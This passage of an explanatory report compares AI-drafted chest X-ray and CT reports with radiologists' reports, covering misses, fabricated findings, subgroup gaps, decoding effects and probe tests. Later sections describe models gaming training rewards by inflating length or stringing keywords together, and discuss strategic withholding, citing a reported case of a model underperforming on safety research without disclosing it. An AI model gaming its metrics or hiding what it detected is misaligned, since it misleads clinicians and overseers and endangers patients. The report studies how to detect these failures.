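AIRead, from Soombit AI, did better than the radiologists on both RADPEER measures and on acceptability. The other four models had more unacceptable misses than the radiologists.

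One reason to be careful with AIRead's result is that the raters barely agreed on which of its drafts contained an unacceptable miss. According to the study's supplement, their agreement was 0.07 for AIRead's drafts, 0.21 for the radiologists' reports and 0.47 for Lingshu's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such scores tend to be low when the error is rare, but most of the cases behind the 5.3 percent were still flagged by only one rater.

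The radiologists were also working under unusual conditions. Residents wrote most of the reports until February 2024, when a national strike left board-certified radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their normal work. The board-certified group had a slightly higher rate of unacceptable misses, 15.8 percent against 13.3 percent for the residents. Some radiologists may have seen the CT before they finalised the X-ray report, which would have helped them. Two senior members of the research team have posts and shares in Soombit AI, as the study's preprint discloses, but a colleague with no ties to the company controlled the data and did the analysis.

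Report length may also affect the ratings. A radiologist who writes five words is deliberately leaving things out, and a rater may count some of those omissions as misses. Length weakens the blinding too, because a rater who sees a 275-word report will guess that a Korean emergency radiologist didn't write it.

#### What counted as a hallucination

The researchers defined hallucination as only information that a single frontal X-ray cannot provide, such as a comparison with an earlier image, a measurement or the patient's history. An invented pneumothorax is a false positive under this definition. In one case from the preprint, Lingshu's draft reported a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman with fever whose X-ray all the readers interpreted as normal. The researchers classed this as a false positive too, although it is a fabricated finding as this report uses the term. AIRead's rate of fabricated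 findings must therefore be higher than its 0.3 percent hallucination rate.

The radiologists' rate of 0.1 percent is low partly because the researchers excluded 19 patients whose original reports contained a comparison, and left three more out of this analysis because their reports contained a measurement. MAIRA-2 may have been at a disadvantage. Its developers built it to use earlier X-rays and side views, but the researchers gave it blanks instead, which may have made it more likely to produce comparisons anyway.

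The raters agreed much more about hallucinations (0.67 across all sources) than about unacceptable misses (0.39), probably because a reference to a nonexistent earlier X-ray is visible in the text, whereas raters have to judge whether a faint opacity belonged in the report.

#### Sensitivity and specificity by finding

After the ratings, thoracic radiologists reviewed the CT scans for 15 findings, and a language model extracted the same findings from the reports. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent for five of the findings.

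| Finding (patients who had it) | Radiologists | AIRead | Lingshu | MAIRA-2 | MedGemma | MedVersa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (257) | 61 / 85 | 78 / 71 | 16 / 89 | 51 / 83 | 77 / 48 | 39 / 87 |
| Pleural effusion (202) | 43 / 97 | 68 / 92 | 21 / 90 | 44 / 91 | 72 / 75 | 48 / 97 |
| Nodule or mass (112) | 21 / 97 | 37 / 87 | 1 / 99 | 7 / 98 | 27 / 83 | 4 / 98 |
| Enlarged heart (75) | 21 / 98 | 87 / 78 | 87 / 62 | 72 / 86 | 73 / 81 | 69 / 87 |
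| Pneumothorax (9) | 78 / 100 | 78 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 56 / 100 | 22 / 98 | 44 / 99 |

The models differ more from one another than AI as a whole differs from radiologists. MedGemma reported 77 percent of lung opacities but also reported one in about half of the patients who had none. Lingshu missed most opacities and all nine pneumothoraces. It was as sensitive as AIRead for an enlarged heart but produced many more false alarms. The radiologists' 21 percent sensitivity for an enlarged heart probably reflects reporting habits as much as missed findings, since reports in the earlier CheXpert comparison often left it out.

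Adding up the study's counts also shows which kind of error was more frequent. The first two columns of figures cover all 15 findings, and the last two cover only lung opacity, pleural effusion and enlarged heart.

| | Missed, all 15 | False, all 15 | Missed, 3 findings | False, 3 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 582 | 73 | 275 | 47 |
| AIRead | 395 | 265 | 131 | 176 |
| Lingshu | 732 | 319 | 384 | 206 |
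| MAIRA-2 | 592 | 159 | 260 | 120 |
| MedGemma | 441 | 422 | 137 | 261 |
| MedVersa | 603 | 148 | 284 | 88 |

Across all 15 findings, the radiologists and all five models missed more findings than they falsely reported. But some of those findings show poorly or not at all on a chest X-ray. For example, CT showed fluid around the heart in 59 patients, and the radiologists and four of the five models reported none of these cases. When only the three common findings were counted, AIRead and MedGemma made more false reports than misses. The choice of findings alone can therefore change which error appears more common for a given model.

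As with recall in general, "missed" here covers both findings that a report didn't mention and findings that it denied.

RADPEER mainly measures misses, so it can favour models that list many possible findings and therefore rarely leave one out. MedGemma's long reports are an example. For a 26-year-old man with a large pneumothorax, its draft included the pneumothorax but also described the compressed lung as a possible tumour, infection, fluid or consolidation. Despite its many false alarms, MedGemma's rate of clinically significant misses (2b or 3b) was about the same as the radiologists'.

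### The 2026 systematic review and its chest X-ray figures

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* covers 101 studies published up to May 15, 2026, just before the emergency department study came out. The reviewers judged 15 to be at moderate risk of bias, 72 at high risk, 14 at serious risk and none at low risk. All 68 studies that they assessed as technical tests of a model had a high or serious risk of bias in how they handled reports that the model failed to produce properly. If researchers drop unusable drafts without saying so, the error rate they report will be too low.

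The reviewers had planned to pool the results but could not, because no outcome had at least two studies with compatible definitions, designs and data. Their summary of safety, which combines clinically significant errors, omissions and unsupported findings, drew on only six studies, and they rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. So there is no pooled omission rate for AI drafts, and averaging the published rates would combine results that aren't comparable.

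The review does give one set of figures that separates the two kinds of error:

| | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| False negative findings | 18.5% (1,584 of 8,580) | 17.8% (1,527 of 8,580) |
| False positive findings | 11.3% (971 of 8,580) | 9.7% (831 of 8,580) |

(The review's running text gives the AI false positives as 1,527, but this is the radiologists' count of false negatives. The 971 in its summary table fits the percentage.)

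These figures come from Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*. They trained a model on 8.8 million chest X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals and tested it on 2,145 other X-rays. Four radiologists rated the reports on each X-ray, so the denominator of 8,580 is the number of ratings (4 × 2,145), and an error that all four noticed counts four times.

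The differences are therefore less certain than a reader might assume from the figure of 8,580. The AI drafts had 57 more false negative ratings than the radiologists' reports, which could come from as few as 15 X-rays. They also had 140 more false positive ratings, which could come from as few as 35 X-rays. Unlike in the MAIRA-X study, the model's disadvantage was larger for false positives than for misses. The raters would have signed 70.5 percent of the AI drafts without changes, compared with 73.3 percent of the radiologists' reports and 29.6 percent of those by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model.

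An AI draft can include a finding that the radiologist's report omitted and still contain fabricated information. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* reproduces a case from Hong and colleagues in which the AI draft reported a broken left collarbone that the radiologist's report did not mention. Two of the three radiologists who set the reference standard confirmed the fracture. The same draft suggested a pneumothorax that none of them saw, and referred to a CT scan that the model never received.

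Hong's model was an early version of AIRead, according to the supplement to the emergency department study. It had slightly more false negatives than radiologists. The later version had far fewer false negatives in the emergency department but over three times as many false positives. The patients, reference standard and rating method also changed between the two studies, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference is due to the newer version.

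Overall acceptability ratings can hide a trade-off between missed findings and false ones. In the comparison described in the first section, AI reports were more sensitive but less specific than radiologists' reports. AuntMinnie reported that seven thoracic radiologists judged the AI reports directly, without reference reports. They found 88.4 percent of the AI reports and 89.2 percent of the radiologists' reports acceptable, according to a summary by ReachMD.

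### Flamingo-CXR and Med-PaLM M

Older models did worse, but it's hard to tell by how much. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, radiologists found 0.29 clinically significant errors per report in drafts by Flamingo-CXR and 0.10 in the originals written by radiologists. In the MAIRA-X study, the corresponding rates of critical errors were 0.06 and 0.03. The AI rate in the MAIRA-X study is about a fifth of the Flamingo-CXR rate, but the rate for radiologists is also lower, at about a third, and radiologists presumably didn't improve that much. Easier cases or more lenient reviewers probably account for a good part of the difference.

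The Flamingo-CXR results also give reason for caution about using preference as a measure, since raters can evidently like a draft that contains more serious errors. In one dataset, at least half of the raters considered the AI draft equal to or better than the clinician's report in 77.7 percent of 300 cases. In a second dataset, the figure was 56.1 percent of 303 cases.

*Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* gives 0.12 to 0.13 omissions and 0.25 to 0.29 clinical errors per report for another early model, Med-PaLM M, depending on the model's size. If the two categories don't overlap, misstatements clearly outnumbered omissions in this case. These rates were similar to earlier error rates for the hospital's own reports, but different radiologists assessed those.

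### RG-MVR: one set of X-rays, two counts

In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe RG-MVR, a research model that looks up similar past reports while it drafts a new one. They trained it on American X-rays, and its performance fell sharply when they tested it on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China.

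Clinicians annotated errors on these 22 examinations twice, using different procedures and definitions. In the first round, they recorded a missed major finding in 15 cases and incorrect or unsupported content in 13. In the second round, two physicians compared RG-MVR with a simpler baseline model. They found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in 20 of the 22 RG-MVR drafts and in all 22 baseline drafts. They also found omissions in every draft from both models.

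False content appeared in 59 percent of the drafts in one round and at least 91 percent in the other. Fan and colleagues rightly don't pool the two rounds or compare their counts.

The second round suggests that changing the model can reduce some types of misstatement. Unsupported comparisons with earlier images appeared in 9 RG-MVR drafts and 20 baseline drafts, and unsupported statements about devices or procedures appeared in 7 RG-MVR drafts and 15 baseline drafts.

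Neither round is strong evidence. Fan and colleagues call both exploratory, and they could not confirm exactly which files the physicians saw. After minor clean-up, the two physicians' free-text notes on what RG-MVR had missed were identical in 21 of 22 cases. Two people working separately are unlikely to choose the same words that often, so the notes may reflect only one opinion. The physicians also did not rate the hospital's own reports, so there is no radiologist error rate to compare with these figures.

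### CT, MRI and endoscopy

Most reader studies of other kinds of images test something other than writing a report from the image. The systematic review's table of 21 studies with clinically interpretable results lists nine from 2026 outside the chest X-ray group. Only two of these tested reports written from images, and both were about endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the body with a camera. Four tested whether a model could write the impression from already written findings, and three tested help with drafting or structuring a report.

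In an impression-writing study, Allen, Balagopal and colleagues (2026) ran a blinded comparison of radiologists' impressions with AI-generated ones for 200 CT reports on cancer patients. Some of the team work for Rad AI, which sells software that generates impressions. A radiologist has already written the findings in studies of this type, so their omission rates don't measure how often a model fails to report a lesion that appears only on the scan.

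The RadMatch benchmark therefore remains the more informative source on CT drafts written directly from scans, although it depends on reference reports. There is even less evidence for MRI. The review includes a blinded 2026 assessment of AI reports on the lower spine, but lists report quality as that study's only outcome.

### Which error is more common

In most of these counts, the AI drafts have more misses than false findings, but so do radiologists' own reports. In the study by Hong and colleagues, false negatives were more common than false positives in both the AI drafts and the radiologists' reports. In the emergency department study, the radiologists had about eight misses for every false finding.

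Results were less uniform when the models were compared with radiologists. MAIRA-X omitted more than radiologists did and made about as many other errors. AIRead missed fewer findings but raised more false alarms, while Lingshu did worse than radiologists on both measures. Developers can also deliberately shift the balance between the two types of error. Which error AI drafts are prone to therefore depends on the model, and probably on the version.

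Even within one study, definitions can change which type of error is more common. For MAIRA-X drafts, the omission rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than the sentence error rate, a difference of about seven of the 1,683 reviews. Counting denied findings as omissions, as ReXVal's raters would have had to, would have widened that gap. Sentence errors would have been more common if a missing sentence about a known abnormality had counted as an incomplete description. The original reports had more sentence errors than omissions, whereas radiologists in the other two studies had more misses than false findings. This difference is probably because "sentence error" includes vague and incomplete wording that the other studies did not count as false positives.

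The way reviewers saw the reports may also have affected the counts. In the MAIRA-X study they had the AI draft and the original report for the same X-ray, and in the emergency department study they had six reports per patient. Reviewers who see a finding in one report are more likely to notice that another omits it, but a radiologist checking a single draft at work does not have this help. These studies may therefore have detected more omissions than radiologists would in practice, though reviewers could still have missed findings that were absent from every report.

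## Which findings and patients are left out

Two models with the same overall omission rate can differ in which findings they omit and in which patients. One might miss faint nodules in everyone, while another leaves out obvious pneumothoraces in older patients. A hospital can look for such patterns without access to the model's internals. It can use images, draft reports and patient records to calculate recall separately for each finding, for common and rare findings, for groups of patients, and for different prompts and decoding settings (the rules for selecting each token).

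Some findings are harder to see than others, which is the main difficulty. Suppose a model drafts reports for 100 younger and 100 older patients, all with a pneumothorax.

| | Large pneumothoraces reported | Small pneumothoraces reported | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |
| Older patients | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 60% |

Recall is 20 percentage points lower in the older patients, but only because more of them had small pneumothoraces. In both groups, the model reports 90 percent of the large ones and 40 percent of the small ones. If recall still differed between the groups for pneumothoraces of the same size, that would be evidence of selective omission. Radiologists should grade the size and visibility of each finding without seeing the draft or the patient's details.

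Comparing prompts or decoding settings is easier, because the image stays the same.

### Common and rare findings

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They used three prompts for each X-ray: describe all findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and list possible diagnoses. The 15,408 outputs contained 44,888 errors, of which 50.3 percent were fabrications and 30.2 percent omissions. The rest included wrong locations, wrong severities and faulty reasoning.

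The balance between fabrications and omissions varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash made 6,143 fabrications and 1,061 omissions, while LLaVA-NeXT made about 2,850 of each. BiomedCLIP, which matches images to a list of labels instead of writing text, made more omissions (2,836) than fabrications (1,794).

The findings that models most often invented were common ones, and those they most often omitted were rare.

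| Most often fabricated | X-rays with it | Rate | Most often omitted | X-rays with it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 261 | 29.6% | Widened central chest outline | 30 | 79.8% |
| Pleural effusion | 275 | 28.2% | Fracture | 18 | 75.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 232 | 24.1% | Pneumothorax | 21 | 71.2% |

The pneumothorax rate is based on only 21 X-rays. It matches 269 of 378 outputs (21 X-rays × 6 models × 3 prompts), which suggests that Wang and Li included answers to yes-or-no questions about other findings. Even if all 126 yes-or-no answers counted as omissions, the models would still have left out the pneumothorax in 143 of the other 252 outputs, or 57 percent. Wang and Li apparently also counted denials of a finding as omissions.

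Software extracted the labels from the original reports, and Wang and Li warn that its mistakes may inflate the omission rates for rare findings. Most of the six models are general-purpose, so a product built to draft reports could do much better.

An uncommon finding, such as a large pneumothorax, can still be easy to see. In one case from *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lingshu omitted a large right pneumothorax that the other models described correctly.

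On chest CT, recall differs widely between common and rare findings. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 conditions by how often they appeared in the CT-RATE test scans and compared recall for the rarest quarter and the most common quarter.

| Model | Recall, rarest conditions | Recall, commonest conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 3.5% | 20.7% |
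| HULU-Med | 5.8% | 30.0% |
| Reg2Rg | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| SAMF | 0.0% | 18.7% |
| CLarGen | 62.8% | 62.2% |

CT-CHAT produced the same normal report, word for word, for 28.9 percent of the scans, and SAMF did so for 20.8 percent. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues call this repetition template collapse. The radiologists' most repeated report covered only 0.8 percent.

CLarGen is designed to avoid leaving out rare conditions. A classifier detects conditions in the image, the system retrieves past reports that mention them, and a language model drafts a report from the detected conditions and the retrieved reports. CLarGen's recall suggests that rare conditions are visible enough to detect, although its precision is lower than CT-CHAT's (0.41 against 0.49). Better image encoders did not improve the reports produced by the usual design. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.39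 to 0.51 for a classifier reading the encoder's output but stayed at about 0.19 for the written reports. Much of the information was therefore probably lost when the reports were written.

### Prompts, decoding and disappearing terms

Changing the prompt can replace one bias with another. When Wang and Li asked Qwen2-VL directly about findings that were present, it answered yes only 20.8 percent of the time. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash answered yes to nearly everything, so they did little better than chance overall. GPT-5.1 made an error in 86.9 percent of its open-ended descriptions and 29.8 percent of its yes-or-no answers, but a yes-or-no answer can be wrong about only one finding.

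Decoding can matter just as much. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) trained a drafting model on 60,000 chest X-rays and tested it with six decoding settings on 2,000 others, balanced by sex. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Beam search tracks several partial texts and keeps the most likely. The other settings draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a higher "temperature" makes unlikely tokens more common.

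To find out which terms disappeared, they compared how strongly each word was associated with women's or men's reports before and after generation. They call this method Clinical Association Displacement. For a word $w$, let $p_F$ and $p_M$ be its share of all words in women's and men's reports, and let $\tilde c_F$ and $\tilde c_M$ be the number of times it appears in each, plus 0.1. Then

$$s(w)=\ln\frac{p_F(w)}{p_M(w)},\qquad z(w)=\frac{s(w)}{\sqrt{1/\tilde c_F(w)+1/\tilde c_M(w)}}$$

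If "mastectomy" appears 60 times in women's reports and twice in men's, and the two sets are equally long, $s$ is about 3.4 and $z$ about 4.8. Parikh and colleagues treat a $z$ beyond ±2 as a strong association and one within ±1 as negligible. A term counts as erased if it has a strong association in the radiologists' reports but has a negligible one or is not mentioned in the drafts.

| | Greedy | Beam search | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
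|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct reports | 0.3% | 0.5% | 36.3% | 97.1% |
| Text similarity (BERTScore) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Erased terms | 32 | 35 | 17 | 4 |
| New associations with one sex | 0 | 3 | 41 | 45 |
| Reversed associations | 0 | 1 | 16 | 33 |

With greedy decoding, the model wrote about six different reports for 2,000 X-rays. Greedy decoding and beam search produced only 22 to 38 different terms, about 5 percent of the radiologists' vocabulary, yet got the highest similarity scores. Some terms lost their association with patient sex, including "mastectomy" and "AICD" (an implanted defibrillator), a term more common in men's reports. Random sampling restored vocabulary but added associations that were not in the radiologists' reports. For example, "pneumothorax" was neutral in the original reports ($z=0.15$) but became strongly associated with men at low temperature ($z=-5.69$).

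LLaVA-Rad showed a similar but milder pattern on the same dataset, with 19 erased terms under greedy decoding and 11 under sampling.

A second measure, Weighted Association Erasure (WAE), averages the squared shift in association over all words, giving frequent words more weight:

$$\text{WAE}=\frac{\sum_w \omega(w)\,z_{\text{disp}}(w)^2}{\sum_w \omega(w)}$$

Here $\omega$ is the word's frequency and $z_{\text{disp}}$ is the change in $s$ divided by its standard error. Weighting by frequency in the radiologists' reports is meant to reveal words the model underuses. But greedy decoding, which lost nearly all the vocabulary, scored best, at 0.19, compared with 9.06 at temperature 0.7. This is because the standard error grows very large when a word disappears. If "mastectomy" is missing from the drafts, for example, both counts fall to 0.1 and the shift is only about 0.7. The number of distinct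 reports is a simpler and better warning sign.

Parikh and colleagues also trained one model on data that was 67 percent male and another on data that was 67 percent female. Similarity scores barely changed, but WAE detected a larger shift in terms associated with the under-represented sex in both cases.

These results come from counting words rather than findings on images, so they cannot distinguish "pneumothorax" from "no pneumothorax". A term that is equally common in both sexes can also disappear without counting as erased. Parikh and colleagues compared patients only by sex, and they note that clinicians still need to check whether the erased terms are important omissions.

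### Differences between patient groups

In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) compared more closely matched cases by pairing each X-ray with a similar-looking one from a patient of a different race, age group or sex whose report had the same finding labels. They scored the drafts with RadGraph-F1, which compares the clinical terms in two reports and the relations between those terms. LLaVA-Rad's scores differed by 13.7 points across racial groups and 27.4 points across age groups. In a model trained to discard demographic information, the gaps were 6.7 and 20.3 points.

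Even these pairs do not hold visibility constant, since a trace of fluid and a large effusion have the same label. The gaps also mix omissions with misstatements. Bhosale and colleagues describe examples in which LLaVA-Rad omitted important conditions for some groups but do not give omission rates.

Other models may not have the same problem. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no noticeable drop in its model's performance for any sex, age or race group. But the paper also measured performance with an overall score, so fewer misstatements in a group could offset more omissions.

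A study of classifiers suggests one way such gaps could arise. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models that give each image a score and report a finding if the score passes a threshold. In each of two hospitals, no model differed significantly between races in how well it ranked X-rays with a finding above those without. But at the shared threshold, 107 models in one hospital and 54 in the other had significantly different false alarm rates between races. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

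The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity. If a drafting model assigned lower probabilities to findings in one group, its drafts for that group would likewise contain fewer fabricated findings and more omissions, even if the model could distinguish normal from abnormal equally well in every group.

### The threshold for reporting a finding

A drafting model has no explicit threshold, but the costs of its errors imply one. Suppose the probability of a pneumothorax is $p$, a miss costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$. Reporting the pneumothorax has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Reporting is therefore better when

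$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, reporting a finding has the lower expected harm when its probability is above 50 percent. If a miss is ten times as harmful, that threshold drops to 1/11, or about 9 percent. For a pneumothorax with a probability of 30 percent, leaving it out is better in the first case (an expected harm of 0.3, against 0.7 for reporting it), and reporting it is better in the second (0.7, against 3 for leaving it out).

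The lower threshold also produces more false findings. About ten in eleven findings reported at a probability of 9 percent are false. Describing such a finding as "possible" in the draft can make the error less serious, but the radiologist still has to check it.

If missing a finding is considered as bad as reporting one that is absent, a model can omit rare findings even when the visual evidence is as strong as for common ones. Suppose an X-ray contains a sign that is 20 times as likely when a finding is present as when it is absent. If 20 percent of patients have the finding, the sign raises its probability to 83 percent, and the draft should include it. If only 1 percent have it, the same sign raises the probability to 17 percent. The draft should then leave the finding out if the two errors are considered equally bad, but include it if a miss is considered ten times as bad.

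Wang and Li's voting experiment shows the same trade-off. They counted a finding as reported only if enough of the six models reported it.

| Models that had to agree | Absent findings reported | Present findings left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

Incomplete training reports push the threshold up. In the comparison of reports with X-rays by Kobayashi and colleagues, the reports did not mention 14 of 32 enlarged hearts. If they affirmed the other 18, a model that learned this habit exactly would give even a certain enlarged heart only a 56 percent chance of a mention. In general, if radiologists mention a share $c$ of the cases that are present,

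$$P(\text{mention})=c\times P(\text{present})$$

If the model mentions a finding only when a radiologist would be more likely than not to mention it, the probability of an enlarged heart has to exceed $0.5/0.56$, or 89 percent, before the model mentions one. The threshold would be 81 percent for atelectasis and 56 percent for pleural effusion. A finding that radiologists mention less than half the time when it is present would never appear. These figures assume that radiologists are equally likely to mention every case of a finding, but they probably leave out mild cases more often, which would raise the threshold for those cases.

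Reports also leave out normal findings. *SemEnrich* (2026) describes software that adds missing normal statements to training reports. It added a normal heart size to 22.0 percent of the MIMIC-CXR reports and "no pneumothorax" to 11.0 percent. Some of these omissions would be legitimate, but a model trained on the original reports may learn to leave out normal findings even when they answer the clinical question.

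Greedy decoding makes the loss worse. Suppose 300 of 1,000 similar X-rays show a pneumothorax, and a model gives each X-ray a 30 percent chance of a mention. Greedy decoding would omit the pneumothorax from every draft. Random sampling would include it in about 300 drafts, but only about 90 of those patients would have one. Sampling varies the drafts but doesn't help the model tell the patients apart.

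### Training rewards that models can game

Many developers train their models further by rewarding reports that score well on an automatic metric, and the result depends heavily on which metric they use. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used GREEN as the reward for CheXagent. The model generated four reports for each of 80,000 training examples, and training then favoured the highest-scoring report over the lowest-scoring one.

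Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) lengthened the average report from 55.8 to 140.2 words, while radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the extra text was repetition. The preferred reports used in training were only 6.9 percent longer than the rejected ones, so DPO seems to have amplified a small difference. Another training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, reached a slightly higher GREEN score (0.328 against 0.325) with much shorter reports, averaging 71.3 words.

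GREEN's formula may explain this. A draft with four matched findings and two omissions scores $4/6$, or 0.67. If GREEN's language model counted each match twice because the draft repeated it, the score would rise to $8/10$, or 0.80, with the same two findings still missing. When a draft was longer than the reference, Hein and colleagues divided its score by the ratio of its length to the reference's. When they used this version to choose the training settings, the average length for DPO fell to 68.7 words.

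Rewarding a model for its RadGraph-F1 score had the opposite effect. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) did this with RadVLM in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, and the average report shrank from 207 to 93 characters. RadGraph-F1 rose slightly, from 19.0 to 20.1, but agreement with the reference reports on 14 standard labels fell from 49.0 to 34.1. A reward that combined several metrics also shortened the reports, to 171 characters, but raised agreement to 57.0, so length alone is a poor sign of omissions. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes another way to game RadGraph-F1, by stringing common medical keywords together into text that makes no sense.

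Word-overlap metrics can favour omissions even when nobody uses them as a training reward. CT-CHAT scored higher than CLarGen on ROUGE-L (0.38 against 0.30) despite much lower recall. *SemEnrich* also lost points for adding correct normal findings when the reference report was brief.

*RadHiera* (2025) gives more weight to errors in the impression that involve dangerous findings, such as pneumothorax. This is sensible, but the threshold for reporting a finding depends on the ratio between the penalties for missing it and for inventing it. If both penalties for pneumothorax rise tenfold, the threshold stays at 50 percent. Lowering it requires a reward that penalises a miss more than a false alarm.

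### Strategic withholding

None of these studies tested for or showed strategic withholding, in which a report-writing model detects a finding but leaves it out to serve some further goal. Incomplete training reports, scoring incentives and decoding could produce the patterns they found without strategic withholding.

The closest evidence of strategic withholding comes from another task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on safety research without disclosing it. A test for strategic withholding in radiology could keep the X-ray and clinical question the same and change only the draft's stated purpose in the prompt.

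## Testing whether the model had information it did not report

In the first section, Models A and D wrote the same incomplete draft for a man with a small pneumothorax, although only Model D had usable information about it. Investigators can try to tell such cases apart with five tests. Some require only a chat window, while others require access to the model's internal activations.

Each test needs a comparison group of similar X-rays without the finding. If a model responds to both groups in the same way, its responses do not show whether it had information about the finding.

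### Tests that need only the model's answers

The simplest test is to ask the model whether the X-ray shows a pneumothorax. Suppose its drafts failed to mention a pneumothorax on 40 X-rays that show one, and investigators ask about those X-rays and 40 others without a pneumothorax. If the model answers yes for 30 of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 4 of those without, it had usable information that its drafts left out. If it answers yes for 38 and 36, it tends to answer yes whether or not a pneumothorax is present.

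Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. Another, a language model that never received the X-rays, scored 91.8 percent on a set of questions in which every finding was present, but no better than chance once the researchers gave equal weight to X-rays with and without the finding.

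A "no" is weaker evidence than a reliable "yes", because a model can have information about a finding without reaching its threshold for answering "yes". But a direct question may bring out more information than a request for a description. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, MedScope-4B, that answered yes-or-no questions correctly on 84.9 percent of images with a lesion. Given an open-ended request instead, it mentioned the lesion on 47.2 percent of 36 images. The two sets of images differed, which could explain part of the gap.

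Investigators can also reword the prompt or randomly sample several draft reports on the same X-ray. Suppose 6 of 20 drafts for the man with the pneumothorax mention it, compared with almost none for similar normal X-rays. The image then raised the probability of mentioning the finding, though not enough for it to appear in a typical draft. If drafts for normal X-rays mention a pneumothorax just as often, the mentions are guesses. If none of the 20 drafts mentions it, the chance of a mention in each draft could still be as high as 14 percent, since $(1-0.14)^{20}\approx 0.05$.

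The third test changes the image and keeps the prompt the same. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, with either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. When the label changed, Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4 percent of the answers it had originally got right. When the label stayed the same, it still changed 25.7 percent. The difference, 22.7 points, measures how far its answers followed the finding. For Mistral-Small-4-119B, the figures were 15.0 and 13.6 percent, so its answers hardly followed the finding.

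If a draft report doesn't contain the word "pneumothorax" but changes in a relevant way when the pneumothorax is removed from the image, for example by adding "lungs fully expanded", then information about the pneumothorax reached the text. If the draft is identical after the removal, no such information reached the text, but it could still be present inside the model.

Blank images are less useful for studying omissions and denials, because many models answer "no" by default. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever the three vision-language models that normally used the image answered a question about a finding, they answered "no". A model's "no" is therefore likely to persist with a blank image, whether or not the model had information about the real X-ray.

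### Token probabilities and probes

Open models, and some commercial ones, let users see the probability of each candidate token. In the earlier example, the model gave "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Small" 0.30 when it began describing the space around the lung. The 0.30 is evidence that the model had information about the pneumothorax only if "Small" gets a lower probability for X-rays without one.

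The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two X-rays with a pneumothorax score 0.30 and 0.20, and two without one score 0.25 and 0.05. The X-ray with the pneumothorax scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, even if all four scores are too low for the model to mention a pneumothorax.

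A high AUROC shows that the image shifted the odds towards the finding. A value near 0.5 shows only that the chosen token carries no such signal, and the model might have expressed the finding elsewhere in the sentence. The model's confidence in one answer cannot replace this comparison. Lotfinia and colleagues found that systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked.

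A probe needs the most access. Investigators run the model on images with known labels and record its activations at one layer as a vector $h$. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{finding present})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

matches the labels as closely as possible, and test the result on other patients. If the probe works on them, the activations contain something that predicts the finding. If it fails, the information may be absent, or it may be in another layer or in a form that a simple formula cannot extract.

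The information may also be in a different part of the image representation. *EasyLens* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found signs of subtle lesions in the vectors for individual image patches that faded when the model combined the patches into a representation of the whole image. A probe trained only on the combined representation could miss such a lesion. A negative result is more convincing if the same method can detect other findings in that model, or the same finding in another model.

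### SelfCue and the surfacing gap

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCue*, used probes to detect 18 abnormalities from the internal representations of a model that drafts chest CT reports. They tested it on 1,564 scans from CT-RATE. The probes' average AUROC was 0.848 at the output of the image encoder and between 0.839 and 0.848 at every layer they examined in the language model. The written reports had an AUROC of only 0.739 when scored with a text classifier that gives each abnormality a probability. They call the difference of 0.109 the surfacing gap. The gap was 0.100 with another image encoder and 0.112 with another language model.

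A probe gives a graded score, whereas a report mostly has to affirm an abnormality or not, and this alone lowers the report's AUROC. A higher AUROC for the probe therefore does not by itself show that the model had the information and left it out.

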